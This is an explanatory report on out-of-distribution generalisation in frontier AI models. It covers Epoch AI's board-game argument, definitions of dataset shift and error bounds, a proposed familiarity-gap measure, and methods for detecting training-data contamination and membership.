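# Out-of-distribution generalisation in frontier AI systems, and whether more training data has closed the gap

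## How these systems are trained, and the claim about their limits

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to do well on tasks that are rare in, or absent from, its training data. The phrase comes from statistics, where a distribution describes which cases occur and how often. An AI model's training distribution describes the tasks and texts it was trained on in the same way, and the rarer a task is in that training, the further out of distribution it is. This matters in practice for frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given date, because people now use them for almost every kind of work, including kinds no developer anticipated.

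The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the capabilities of these models as "jagged" because the same systems excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. It lists unfamiliar interfaces, unusual problems and languages that are less common in the training data among their weak spots. An obvious explanation is that models do well where their training data is dense and badly where it is thin. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, argued for a version of this explanation, using a board game as evidence. Judging that argument requires a rough understanding of how these models are trained and tested.

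### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network text from across the internet, often with images and audio as well, and the network predicts what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the same error less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and billions or trillions of examples. The resulting model has learned grammar, chemistry and the rules of chess because text about them appears again and again in the data. It learns much less about a game that appears only in one rulebook and a few forum threads.

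Later stages refine the model, and the most important method for this report is reinforcement learning. Developers place the model in an environment, a simulated task with automatic scoring. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe how this works. The model receives a prompt and a set of permitted actions, such as running code or clicking buttons. It makes multiple attempts, and a grader, typically a program, scores each one. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make the strategies behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. In one of their examples, the model uses a copy of a spreadsheet application to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the output with a reference solution. In another, the model has to fix a bug in a code repository, and the grader runs the repository's tests.

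Reinforcement learning uses differences between a model's attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. So reinforcement learning mostly builds on what a model can already do occasionally. For a task far beyond its current ability, the model must first train on easier tasks until it sometimes succeeds at the harder one.

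Developers spend heavily on training tasks and environments. In interviews, Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for a typical task and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a workplace product such as Slack. They also cite a press report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Human-made training data was already a large business before that. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, once one of the laboratories' largest data contractors, above $1.4 billion. Environments for mathematics and coding came first, and office work was a major area of growth at the time of the interviews. The market is largely hidden from public view, so outsiders cannot simply look up which tasks were used to train a given model.

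### What a model can pick up while it works

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed during ordinary use. A model can then learn from experience within a task only through its context window, the text it can process at one time. The window's length is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The window holds the instructions, any documents supplied, and a record of what the model has done so far and the results. If a model loses a game because it spent its best cards in the first round, it can use that experience in the next game only if the record of the loss is still in the window.

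When a long task overflows the context window, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the working history with a summary so that the model can continue. A summary drops detail, so testers may also give the model a folder of notes that it can write, edit and reread. Epoch AI's board-game test, documented in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, sets compaction at 250,000 tokens for most models. Compaction then happens several times in a single playthrough, and notes are the only way to carry specific information across. The threshold can affect scores substantially. When Epoch compared two settings, the lower one raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13.3 percentage points and cut that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 11.9.

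A harness (some writers say scaffold) is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. It passes information to the model, carries out the actions the model requests, and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together. A harness can go out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness. The article warns that the assumptions behind such fixes go stale as models improve.

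Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and harness. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, which is a particular concern for claims that models cannot do something. Contamination, the presence of test items or close equivalents in the training data, can make a model look stronger than it is, because the model can reproduce a memorised answer instead of working one out. Epoch AI warns alongside its own benchmark results that models may have seen the same or similar questions in training.

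### The board game and the claim

Testers like obscure games because they reduce the risk of contamination while keeping the test well defined. Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game in which the player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives. The tester can supply the full rules, so a poor score need not mean that the model was never told how to play. The score is an exact count of objectives completed, out of 21. Models have probably had little prior exposure to the game, since it is relatively little known and Epoch AI notes that the internet broadly lacks useful advice on playing its version well. Epoch AI also wanted a game that needs almost no spatial reasoning, because many models are weaker with images than with text, and one long enough to leave room for improvement. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the tested portion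 once, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

Although the game is obscure, the pretraining data may well include some description of it, and building a deck of cards to suit a strategy is a familiar idea from many better-known games. Epoch treats learning a game as a reasonable proxy for learning a new job because both involve figuring something out from scratch. That is plausible, though few jobs come with a complete rulebook and an exact score.

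The claim appears at the end of Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on 1 July. Having found that leading models played far below an expert and did not improve with repetition, Epoch reasoned in three steps:

1. It is harder than it used to be to tell where a model's training distribution ends, because companies have put billions of dollars' worth of data into it.
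2. Focused training could plausibly raise scores on Earthborne Rangers and games like it, so companies have probably just not made this a priority.
3. The weak scores are therefore evidence that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions".

Epoch first conceded that nobody outside the companies can check directly whether a model's training covered a game of this kind. It then reasoned that if training would help, and scores are still low, the training has probably not happened. Finally, it generalised from one game to AI systems as a whole. Epoch hedged all of this. It wrote "plausible", "likely" and "fairly", put "for now" in the heading above the passage, and acknowledged that some simple change of tools or harness might have drawn out better play. It offered no training experiment and no evidence from inside a company to support the second step, which remains a judgement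 about what training could do and what companies have chosen to do.

Scores on unfamiliar games then rose sharply in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games built to be new to every player, every frontier model tested at launch had scored below 1%, according to the trade publication R&D World. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. Since that model's release, Epoch AI has also found frontier models averaging above the median human on Earthborne Rangers, so the July claim needs to be reassessed in light of these later results.

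### Three ways the gap could close

The familiarity gap is the difference between a model's score on familiar tasks and its score on unfamiliar tasks that are equally hard for people new to both. It could close through coverage, transfer, or learning during the task. These explanations have quite different implications for Epoch's claim, and an invented game helps distinguish them.

Saltmarsh is an imaginary card game that has never been published. The player holds five cards, lays one each turn and draws a replacement. Reeds and eels go into a row, and each eel scores one point for every reed already there. A lantern stays outside the row; it banks the row's points and clears the row. A row that reaches seven cards floods and scores nothing. The best possible row is three reeds followed by three eels, for nine points, but the player loses those points without a lantern kept in hand to bank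 them. A frontier model might be good at well-known card games but bad at Saltmarsh, playing its lanterns early for a point or two and having none left to bank its long rows before they flood.

Coverage means adding the missing kind of task to the training data. The developer writes a simulated version of Saltmarsh with automatic scoring and trains the model on thousands of games using reinforcement learning. This changes the weights, and the next release saves its lanterns. The gap has closed for Saltmarsh because the game is now inside the training distribution. If the developer has only added coverage, the model will be as weak as before at the next unpublished game. Epoch's middle step is the claim that adding coverage would probably work and that companies have probably not bothered to do it.

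Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on other kinds. Here the developer has never heard of Saltmarsh, but has trained the model on hundreds of other games, some of which reward holding a card back until it is needed. The new model saves a lantern in its first game. How far training transfers is an empirical question, and the answer seems to vary with the subject. One founder of a company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well to other capabilities.

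Learning during the task does not change the model's weights. The model plays ten games of Saltmarsh in one session, loses several rows to floods, writes in its notes that it should hold a lantern once a row has four cards, and scores higher in the tenth game than in the first. If a tester deletes the notes and opens a new session, the model loses that improvement. Epoch designed its test to detect this kind of improvement. It had models play Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times in a row, told them the aim was a high score on the final fifth of the playthroughs, and encouraged them to take notes.

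The pattern of scores helps somewhat to distinguish coverage, transfer and learning during the task. A better first game suggests coverage or transfer, while scores that rise from early to late games within a session suggest learning during the task. On this basis, Epoch AI said in July that the previous year's modest gains came from higher initial scores, with no sign of better learning during the task. Separating coverage from transfer is harder for an outsider, since a good first game of Saltmarsh looks the same whether the developer trained the model on Saltmarsh itself or only on distantly related games. The routes can also combine. For example, a model trained on many long tasks that reward careful note-taking might learn an unfamiliar game faster than its predecessor did, because the ability to learn had transferred.

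If September's scores are higher because the training data now covers more games, then models are still limited by their training distributions. Substantial transfer, or real learning during the task, would be evidence against the claim that models are limited in this way.

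## What "out of distribution" means

The claim that training distributions limit AI systems depends on being able to say how far a task is from what a model was trained on. Statisticians start with the distribution P that produced the training examples and the distribution Q that produces the test examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as a position in a card game, with a right answer y, such as the best card to play. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) defines the out-of-distribution problem as doing well on the test when P and Q differ.

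Taken literally, this covers too much, because P and Q differ as soon as the test contains slightly more long questions than the training data did. The survey also notes that no model can generalise to a test that bears no resemblance to its training. Almost every interesting case lies between these extremes, so we need to know how P and Q differ, and by how much.

### What can change between training and test

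In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, so P(x) ≠ Q(x), but any given input still has the same right answer, so P(y|x) = Q(y|x). Suppose a model trains on beginners' games of Saltmarsh, the imaginary card game, and is then given positions from experts' games. Experts build longer rows, so the mix of positions changes, but the best move in any given position stays the same.

In concept shift, by contrast, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. If the publisher of the card game Saltmarsh adds a rule that eels lose points for each reed, the right card to play changes even when the hand and row are the same.

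These definitions come from Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, and apply to problems where the input determines the answer. They wanted to standardise the terms because published definitions of covariate shift contradicted one another, and one paper contained two that were not equivalent. They set aside the case where inputs and answers both change, which they called rare and considered impossible to solve. It does seem impossible in the general case, because if the answers can change arbitrarily for inputs outside the training data, the data can't constrain predictions there.

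Covariate shift has a mild form and a severe one. The support of P is the set of inputs that P could produce. In the mild form, Q produces only inputs from that set but changes how often each occurs, which is a change of density. Lecture slides by Mohri treat this, when the right answers stay the same, as a special problem called sample bias correction. A large enough training sample will contain every kind of test input. In the severe form, Q produces inputs outside the support, so more examples from P will never include them and the model has to extrapolate.

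A model can also fail when the rule that determines the answers stays fixed, because it learned a shortcut. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with pictures of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour correlates with the correct label in the training pictures, and the correlation is reversed in the test pictures. The shape of a digit still determines the answer, but a model that learned to rely on colour will get it wrong. Ye and colleagues call this correlation shift and contrast it with diversity shift, which comes from features that occur only in the training data or only in the test data.

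### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional novelty is a new arrangement of familiar parts. Saltmarsh has a hand of cards, a row that builds up value and a reason to hold one card back. All of these are common in published games, but no published game combines them in this way. Whether Saltmarsh is inside the support depends on whether one counts words, rules or whole games. The words of its rulebook are certainly inside, most of the individual rules probably are, and the game as a whole is not.

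In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) ran an experiment that separates some of these cases. They defined a tiny programming language with one variable and nine operators, such as addition and square root, and listed about 7 million programs with up to six operators. They then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to reconstruct a program from 1,000 of its input-output pairs. Because they had built the whole space of programs, they could measure how far any test program lay from the training set, in its structure and in the shape of the curve it computes.

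To test extrapolation, Voigt and colleagues trained models on the central 80% of the space and tested them on the outer 20%. When the curves were new, the models solved 13.1% of programs at the first attempt, the same as for held-out programs from the centre. When the structures were new, the success rate fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative loss of about 30%, even though the programs used the same nine operators throughout.

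In one case, a change of density within the support reduced performance even more. A model trained on programs chosen for varied curves solved 30.5% of test programs chosen the same way, but only about 10% of those chosen for varied structure. A model trained on a more diverse sample scored about 19% on both tests, so the second was not simply harder. A task that is rare in the training data can therefore be more difficult for a model than one that is absent from it. These percentages should not be applied to frontier models, because the models tested were very small, answered without intermediate reasoning, and had low success rates on every test.

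### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a predictor can do when it moves from one distribution to another. It applies to predictors that sort inputs into two classes:

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The error on P is how often the predictor gets familiar inputs wrong.

The divergence d(P, Q) depends on the set of predictors that the training method could have chosen. Any two of these predictors disagree at some rate on inputs from P and at some rate on inputs from Q. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of predictors. Disagreement matters because if two predictors agree on nearly all the training inputs but disagree on half of the test inputs, they cannot both be right on the test inputs, and the training data gives almost no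 help in choosing between them.

Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction is an extreme version of this problem. Corfield's *Projection and Projectability* connects it to dataset shift. Every emerald observed so far fits the rule "emeralds are green", but also the rule "emeralds are green if first observed before a certain future date, and blue otherwise". The two rules differ only on emeralds first observed from that date on. People reject the second rule because of background knowledge about minerals and light. Observing more green emeralds before that date would not justify rejecting it.

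Finally, λ is the lowest combined error on P and Q that any single available predictor can achieve. When λ is large, no available predictor does well on both distributions, and success on P is a poor guide to success on Q.

In a simplified Saltmarsh decision, suppose the player should bank the row now if it is long and not otherwise. The training positions come from beginners, who bank early and rarely see a long row, and the test positions come from experts.

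| Row | Share of training positions (P) | Share of test positions (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 25% | 30% |
| Long | 5% | 50% |

Suppose training can only choose among four rules: never bank, bank long rows, bank medium and long rows, or always bank. It settles on "never bank", which is wrong on 5% of the training positions. "Never bank" and "bank medium and long rows" disagree on 30% of the training positions and 80% of the test positions. That is a difference of 50 points, and no other pair differs by more. λ is zero because "bank long rows" is right everywhere. The bound is therefore 5 + 50 + 0 = 55%, and the actual error on the test is 50%.

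Now suppose a new edition reverses every right answer, and training had produced the rule "bank long rows", which was right on every old position. That rule is wrong on every test position. The best joint predictor is "never bank", which is wrong on 5% of the training positions and 50% of the test positions, so λ is 55%. The bound becomes 0 + 50 + 55 = 105%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%.

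Nobody can carry out this calculation for a frontier model. It requires a sample from P, and developers do not publish their training data. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the corpora are so large that it is difficult to define what was *not* in them. Estimating λ requires right answers for the test distribution, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of those would not need to rely on the old training data. They also found the divergence computationally intractable even for simple linear classifiers, so they used an approximation that can be too low. The divergence can only grow as the set of possible predictors grows, and a very large neural network can represent an enormous number of predictors, including many as odd as the blue-emerald rule. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no answers, whereas a frontier model writes text and takes long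 sequences of actions.

The bound's values can be useless in much simpler settings too. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative product reviews and tested them on clothing reviews. When the training data was book or DVD reviews, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. The real errors did follow the shape of the bound, with more distant training data leading to higher error.

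I think the bound is best read as a list of what can go wrong: a model may do poorly even on familiar inputs, the training data may not determine the answers on new inputs, or no single predictor may fit both kinds of input. Because the bound is only an upper limit on error, a model can still do well when the divergence is large, so distance from the training data alone can't predict a low score.

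### The familiarity gap, and how it differs from effective robustness

For frontier models, a more practical quantity is the familiarity gap. Let F be a set of familiar tasks and U a set of unfamiliar ones. M(F) and M(U) are the model's average scores on them, and H(F) and H(U) are the average scores of people who are new to both and get the same instructions and the same amount of time. Then:

familiarity gap = M(F) − M(U), with F and U chosen so that H(F) = H(U)

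Suppose a model scores 80% on a well-known card game and 50% on Saltmarsh. If novices score 60% on both, the familiarity gap is 30 points. If novices score 60% on the well-known game and 35% on Saltmarsh, most of the model's drop is probably because Saltmarsh is harder. When equally difficult games aren't available, a tester can subtract the novices' drop from the model's, which leaves a familiarity gap of 30 − 25 = 5 points. This correction assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which is doubtful near the top and bottom.

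Testers have to match the games' difficulty using human performance, because familiarity affects the models' scores. If they used the models' scores to decide which games are hard, they would classify the unfamiliar games as hard, and the gap would disappear by definition. The people must be new to both tasks for a similar reason. Experienced chess players would make chess look easy because they know it better than the other game. The match can never be perfect, since adults who have never seen Saltmarsh have usually played some other card game.

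A score on Earthborne Rangers gives only M(U), one of the two terms in the subtraction. If a later model scores higher on the game, the gap has narrowed only if its scores on equally hard familiar games rose by less. If the familiar scores have already reached 100%, any improvement on the unfamiliar game narrows the gap.

Research on image classifiers uses a related measure, effective robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 classifiers, comparing their accuracy on a standard test with their accuracy on shifted tests, such as a newly collected set of similar pictures. They give an example of why the shifted score alone can mislead. One model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted score, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Their measure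 is:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Here β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models typically reach at a given standard accuracy. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% and 90% on the standard test typically score 68% and 79% on the shifted one. A model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one then has an effective robustness of +7 points, while a model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −3 points.

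Effective robustness compares a model with other models, whereas the familiarity gap compares its drop with people's. This matters for the claim about training distributions because, if every developer's data leaves out the same kinds of games, every model will do badly on them and the trend line β will already reflect that shared weakness. A typical model would then have zero effective robustness but a large familiarity gap. Taori and colleagues could tell that their ordinary classifiers had a real deficit only because earlier work had found that people score about equally well on the original and newly collected pictures.

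### Trying the definitions on hard cases

Suppose a model is given a new board game with its rulebook in the prompt. The rules are part of the input, and together with the position they determine which moves are good. The right answer for any given input has not changed, so this is covariate shift. Whether the input lies outside the support is much less clear, because almost any text has some probability, however small, under a distribution as broad as the internet. This makes the support nearly useless as a dividing line for language models. Compositional novelty is a better description, and the degree of novelty then depends on how much of the game's strategy other games share.

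Suppose a chess variant swaps the moves of bishops and knights. If x is the board position alone, the same position now has a different best move, which is concept shift. If x also includes the sentence announcing the swap, no right answer has changed, so there is no concept shift. Corfield makes the general point that a shift can appear or disappear with the choice of input variables. Under either description, a model that has learned to link the look of a position with a good move will probably make the same mistake of playing ordinary chess. This resembles the coloured digits example, and a slight variant of a very familiar game could therefore be harder for a model than a game for which it has no strong habits. People who have never learned chess should find ordinary chess and the variant about equally hard, so the pair is well suited to measuring a familiarity gap.

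If the sequel to a well-known game comes out after an AI developer has collected its training data, the data won't include the sequel's new cards and characters, but it may include many strategy guides to the original. The names in the sequel would be new to the model, though the mechanics may be almost entirely familiar. A good score would be evidence of transfer from the original game, but rather weak evidence of how the model would do on games with no famous predecessor.

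Suppose a textbook asks for the speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in 3 hours, and a tester changes the numbers to 217 kilometres and 7 hours. The new sentence may never have appeared in any training set, but hardly anyone would call the problem out of distribution. There is no concept shift either, because speed is still distance divided by time, and the answer changes from 60 to 31 km/h only because the input changed. A model that solves only the first version has probably memorised the answer. Its failure on the second shows that it never learned to do the familiar task.

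### The objection that the notion is circular

Suppose a model fails at Saltmarsh, and someone explains that Saltmarsh is out of distribution, but their only evidence is the failure. If a new model succeeds a year later and they conclude that Saltmarsh must have entered the training data, they are using the claim in a way that no result could count against.

Epoch AI came close to circular reasoning in July when it inferred from low scores that companies had probably not trained their models on such games. The argument isn't fully circular, because Epoch also had separate evidence that the game was obscure. But that evidence shows only that the game itself is rare in public text, not how similar it is to whatever the companies built or bought privately.

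Loose usage of this kind is common in research too. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language systems, found that a relatively large and growing share of studies claim to test generalisation without explicitly considering how the test data relates to the training data. It suggests the main cause is the use of huge, often private training corpora, which make the comparison very hard.

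A second objection is that "out of distribution" lumps many abilities together. A model might score badly on an unfamiliar game because it misreads an unusual rule, plans poorly over a long session, keeps bad notes or falls back on habits from another game. Only some of these have much to do with unfamiliarity. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four kinds of out-of-distribution data and warn that the single label could lead people to believe they have made general progress when it holds only in limited cases. Ye and colleagues found such limited progress when they tested training methods meant to improve out-of-distribution performance. Most of the methods beat ordinary training on no more than one of two kinds of shift, diversity shift and correlation shift.

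Researchers can answer the charge of circularity by fixing the measure of novelty before testing. Voigt and colleagues did this by computing every program's distance from the training set without regard to which programs the models would solve. Nobody outside the companies can do the same for a frontier model, but some rougher measures also don't depend on scores. A tester could count how much public text discusses each game, or ask experienced players to rate how closely its strategy resembles that of famous games, and publish the ranking before any model plays. The claim could then be tested, because it implies that among games equally hard for novices, models should score lower on the more novel ones.

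Fixing the measure in advance does less to stop different kinds of shift from being lumped together. A ranking by novelty can show that scores fall as games become less familiar, but not which ability is failing. To find that out, a tester has to vary one thing at a time, for example by changing a game's names but keeping its rules. Farquhar and Gal offer a template for stating exactly which shift a study covers, which would at least help readers avoid mistaking a result about one kind of shift for a result about all of them.

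### A matter of degree that moves

It is hard to draw a strict line between inputs that are in distribution and inputs that are out of it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) cites a finding that even ordinary test pictures almost never lie in the convex hull of the training pictures, meaning that no weighted average of training pictures reproduces them. By this standard, only the training examples are clearly in distribution, and handling almost any new picture counts as extrapolation.

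*Does "generalization" generalize?*, a blog post by shash42, argues for treating generalisation as a spectrum. On this view, a model's success depends on how far a request is from its training data and how much its developers optimised it for similar requests. Models often do well on requests that combine kinds of material they have already seen. What counts as out of distribution also changes, because developers can now buy targeted training data for almost any kind of task that someone can describe. Users then bring the improved model new problems, which expose new weaknesses.

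This seems right to me. It means the claim about training distributions has to name a model, since Saltmarsh may be far out of distribution for one release and well within distribution for the next. It also means "fairly limited" describes how steeply scores fall as tasks of equal human difficulty become more novel. Coverage leaves scores falling just as steeply beyond the added games, while transfer and learning during the task make the decline more gradual.

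## Why the edge of the training data is hard to find

Judging how far the imaginary card game Saltmarsh lies from a model's training data requires knowing what that data contains. Outsiders don't know this for frontier models. Developers may know it less well than expected, because their standard checks look for matching words and miss material that teaches the same thing in other words.

### Private data and disguised duplicates

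Much pretraining text comes from the public internet, so outsiders can guess what it contains. The contents of purchased tasks are harder to guess, because a contractor may write them for a single customer and never put them online. Private training environments pose the same problem.

Synthetic data, which models write to train other models, makes the edge harder to find even for someone who can see all the data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now often generate rewordings of existing material on purpose and at scale. Deleting a test question from the training data leaves its rewordings in place. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), fragments of solutions and online discussions can also remain after the clean-up and point a model towards the right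 answer.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if the two share a logical core, so that learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. Training on such items is called soft contamination. For example, a card game about harvests with the same rules as Saltmarsh would be a semantic duplicate, even if the two rulebooks shared almost no sentences.

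Spiesberger and colleagues measured how common semantic duplicates are in the training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data. They searched everything from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining text. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For each test question, they took the training items with the closest lists and had a language model judge which were true duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

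The Olmo team had already filtered its data to remove test questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced that filter, it removed 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones, and no other method they tried removed more than 6.5%. Their definition of a duplicate is generous, since it includes training items that pose a more general problem than the test question. But their judge missed nearly a third of one kind of CodeForces duplicate, so the true duplicate rate under that definition is probably higher.

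The researchers trained Olmo 3 on generated duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on the questions with duplicates and on those without. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR questions made almost no difference. On a separate set of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at about 28%, which suggests that the model had learned to answer MuSR's kind of question and little else. The puzzles are a weak check, though, because random guessing already scores about 24%.

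Results on other tests were mixed. Duplicates of logic-grid puzzles barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Duplicates of MBPP exercises also raised accuracy on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like transfer.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate any given MBPP problem, and applied that rate to MuSR. Three small models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the questions without duplicates than the same models trained on clean data. However, because the researchers duplicated 125 questions at once, MuSR duplicates made up 5% of the training mix, which is a lot for one kind of question.

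Translation can also disguise a duplicate. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small open models on Arabic translations of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and tested them on the English originals. All four improved, by between 3 and 11 points. Results were mixed on a reading test that supplies the relevant passage, and one model got much worse. Because the exposure was deliberate and concentrated, the experiment doesn't measure how often translated test questions affect real models, but it shows that a model can benefit from material that a search in the test's own language would miss.

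### Searching the training text

If the training data is available, the most direct method is to search it. The search engine infini-gram makes this practical for trillions of tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how infini-gram sorts every suffix of the corpus (the text from a given position to the end) alphabetically in advance. All the places where a phrase occurs are then next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, so a computer can count them without reading the whole corpus.

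The original index takes up about six times as much space as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index less than half the size of the text, which let them cover 46 terabytes. To check a test question, they cut it into overlapping strings of 50 characters and calculated the share that appears in the corpus. They called the question clean if the share was below 20% and dirty if it was at least 80%. Of 24 widely used tests, 12 had non-trivial contamination, with a rate of up to 40% for SQuAD, a reading test.

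OLMoTrace works in the other direction, from a model's answer back to the training data. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data and keeps those made of the least common words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, then merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. For one OLMo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer on average.

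Liu and colleagues give an example in which OLMo solved a maths competition problem and the tool found one line of the calculation verbatim in the training data. The match doesn't show whether OLMo had memorised the line or calculated it, and they warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer.

Exact search also breaks down when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test in which OLMoTrace searched for the source of code whose variables had been renamed. Every new name interrupts the match. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

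Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data, so they can only search public text. A match doesn't prove that the developer kept the page in the training set, and finding no match doesn't show whether the material was in purchased, private or generated data.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest methods work because a model tends to predict text it was trained on slightly better than other text. The tester usually needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token, and gets a score for each text. Researchers measure how well these scores work with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

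Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest known methods. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters, and used 128 reference models per attack. When the target model had seen its data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC never reached 0.7. Repetition made detection easier, raising the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74 when one small model went through half the data twice instead of all of it once. Nobody outside a frontier developer could afford to train 128 reference models of frontier size, so these results are probably close to the best an outsider could achieve.

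Methods that need less compute do no better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on OLMo 2. It matched the training texts and the comparison texts for vocabulary, and where possible for date and quality, so that irrelevant differences could not help a method succeed. The best methods averaged an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material. Results are worse on closed models, where outsiders see less. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.42 and 0.57 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

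The signal is likely to be weak because a single text leaves little trace in a model trained on trillions of tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that membership is also blurred, because a text from outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it. The methods fail completely on disguised duplicates, such as translations. Abbas and colleagues trained models on Arabic translations of the English exam questions, which raised the models' scores. When they applied a standard method to these models, its AUC on the English questions was below 0.5 in every case.

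Testing a whole collection of texts at once is more promising, because many weak signals can add up to a clear one. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes this approach, called dataset inference, which compares the suspect collection with a reference collection that the model has certainly not seen. The two collections must otherwise be alike. That may be feasible for a set of exam questions, but it is hard to see what could serve as the reference collection for a single obscure board game.

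Even a perfect membership test could show that the rulebook of Saltmarsh was not in the training data, but not how many similar games were, which is what matters here.

### Material newer than the model

Another approach does not require examining the training data. Developers often state a cutoff date for this data, and a text written after that date can't have been in it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023, so a programming problem first published in April 2024 should have been new to the model. If both the cutoff and the publication date are trustworthy, the tester has strong assurance that the model has not memorised that exact problem.

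The assurance expires when the developer releases a model with a later cutoff. It also doesn't rule out similarity to older problems in the training data. A problem published yesterday may have the same logical core as one from ten years ago. Voigt and colleagues, whose program-synthesis experiment was discussed in the previous section, object that nobody can measure how far such a problem is from the training data without access to that data.

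Relying on cutoff dates has also led to misleading results in research on membership inference. Several studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 when they treated texts from before the cutoff as training data and compared them with later texts. But old and new texts differ in other ways. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work in which a classifier could tell the two groups apart without using the model, so a high AUC on such a test does not show that a method has detected training data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42.

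### Signals inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs that an input is unfamiliar. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, did this with sparse autoencoders. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to describe each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the list from that description. In the main experiment, the lists had 512 numbers and the dictionary had 4,096 features. Researchers use the method because many of the features seem to correspond to concepts people recognise.

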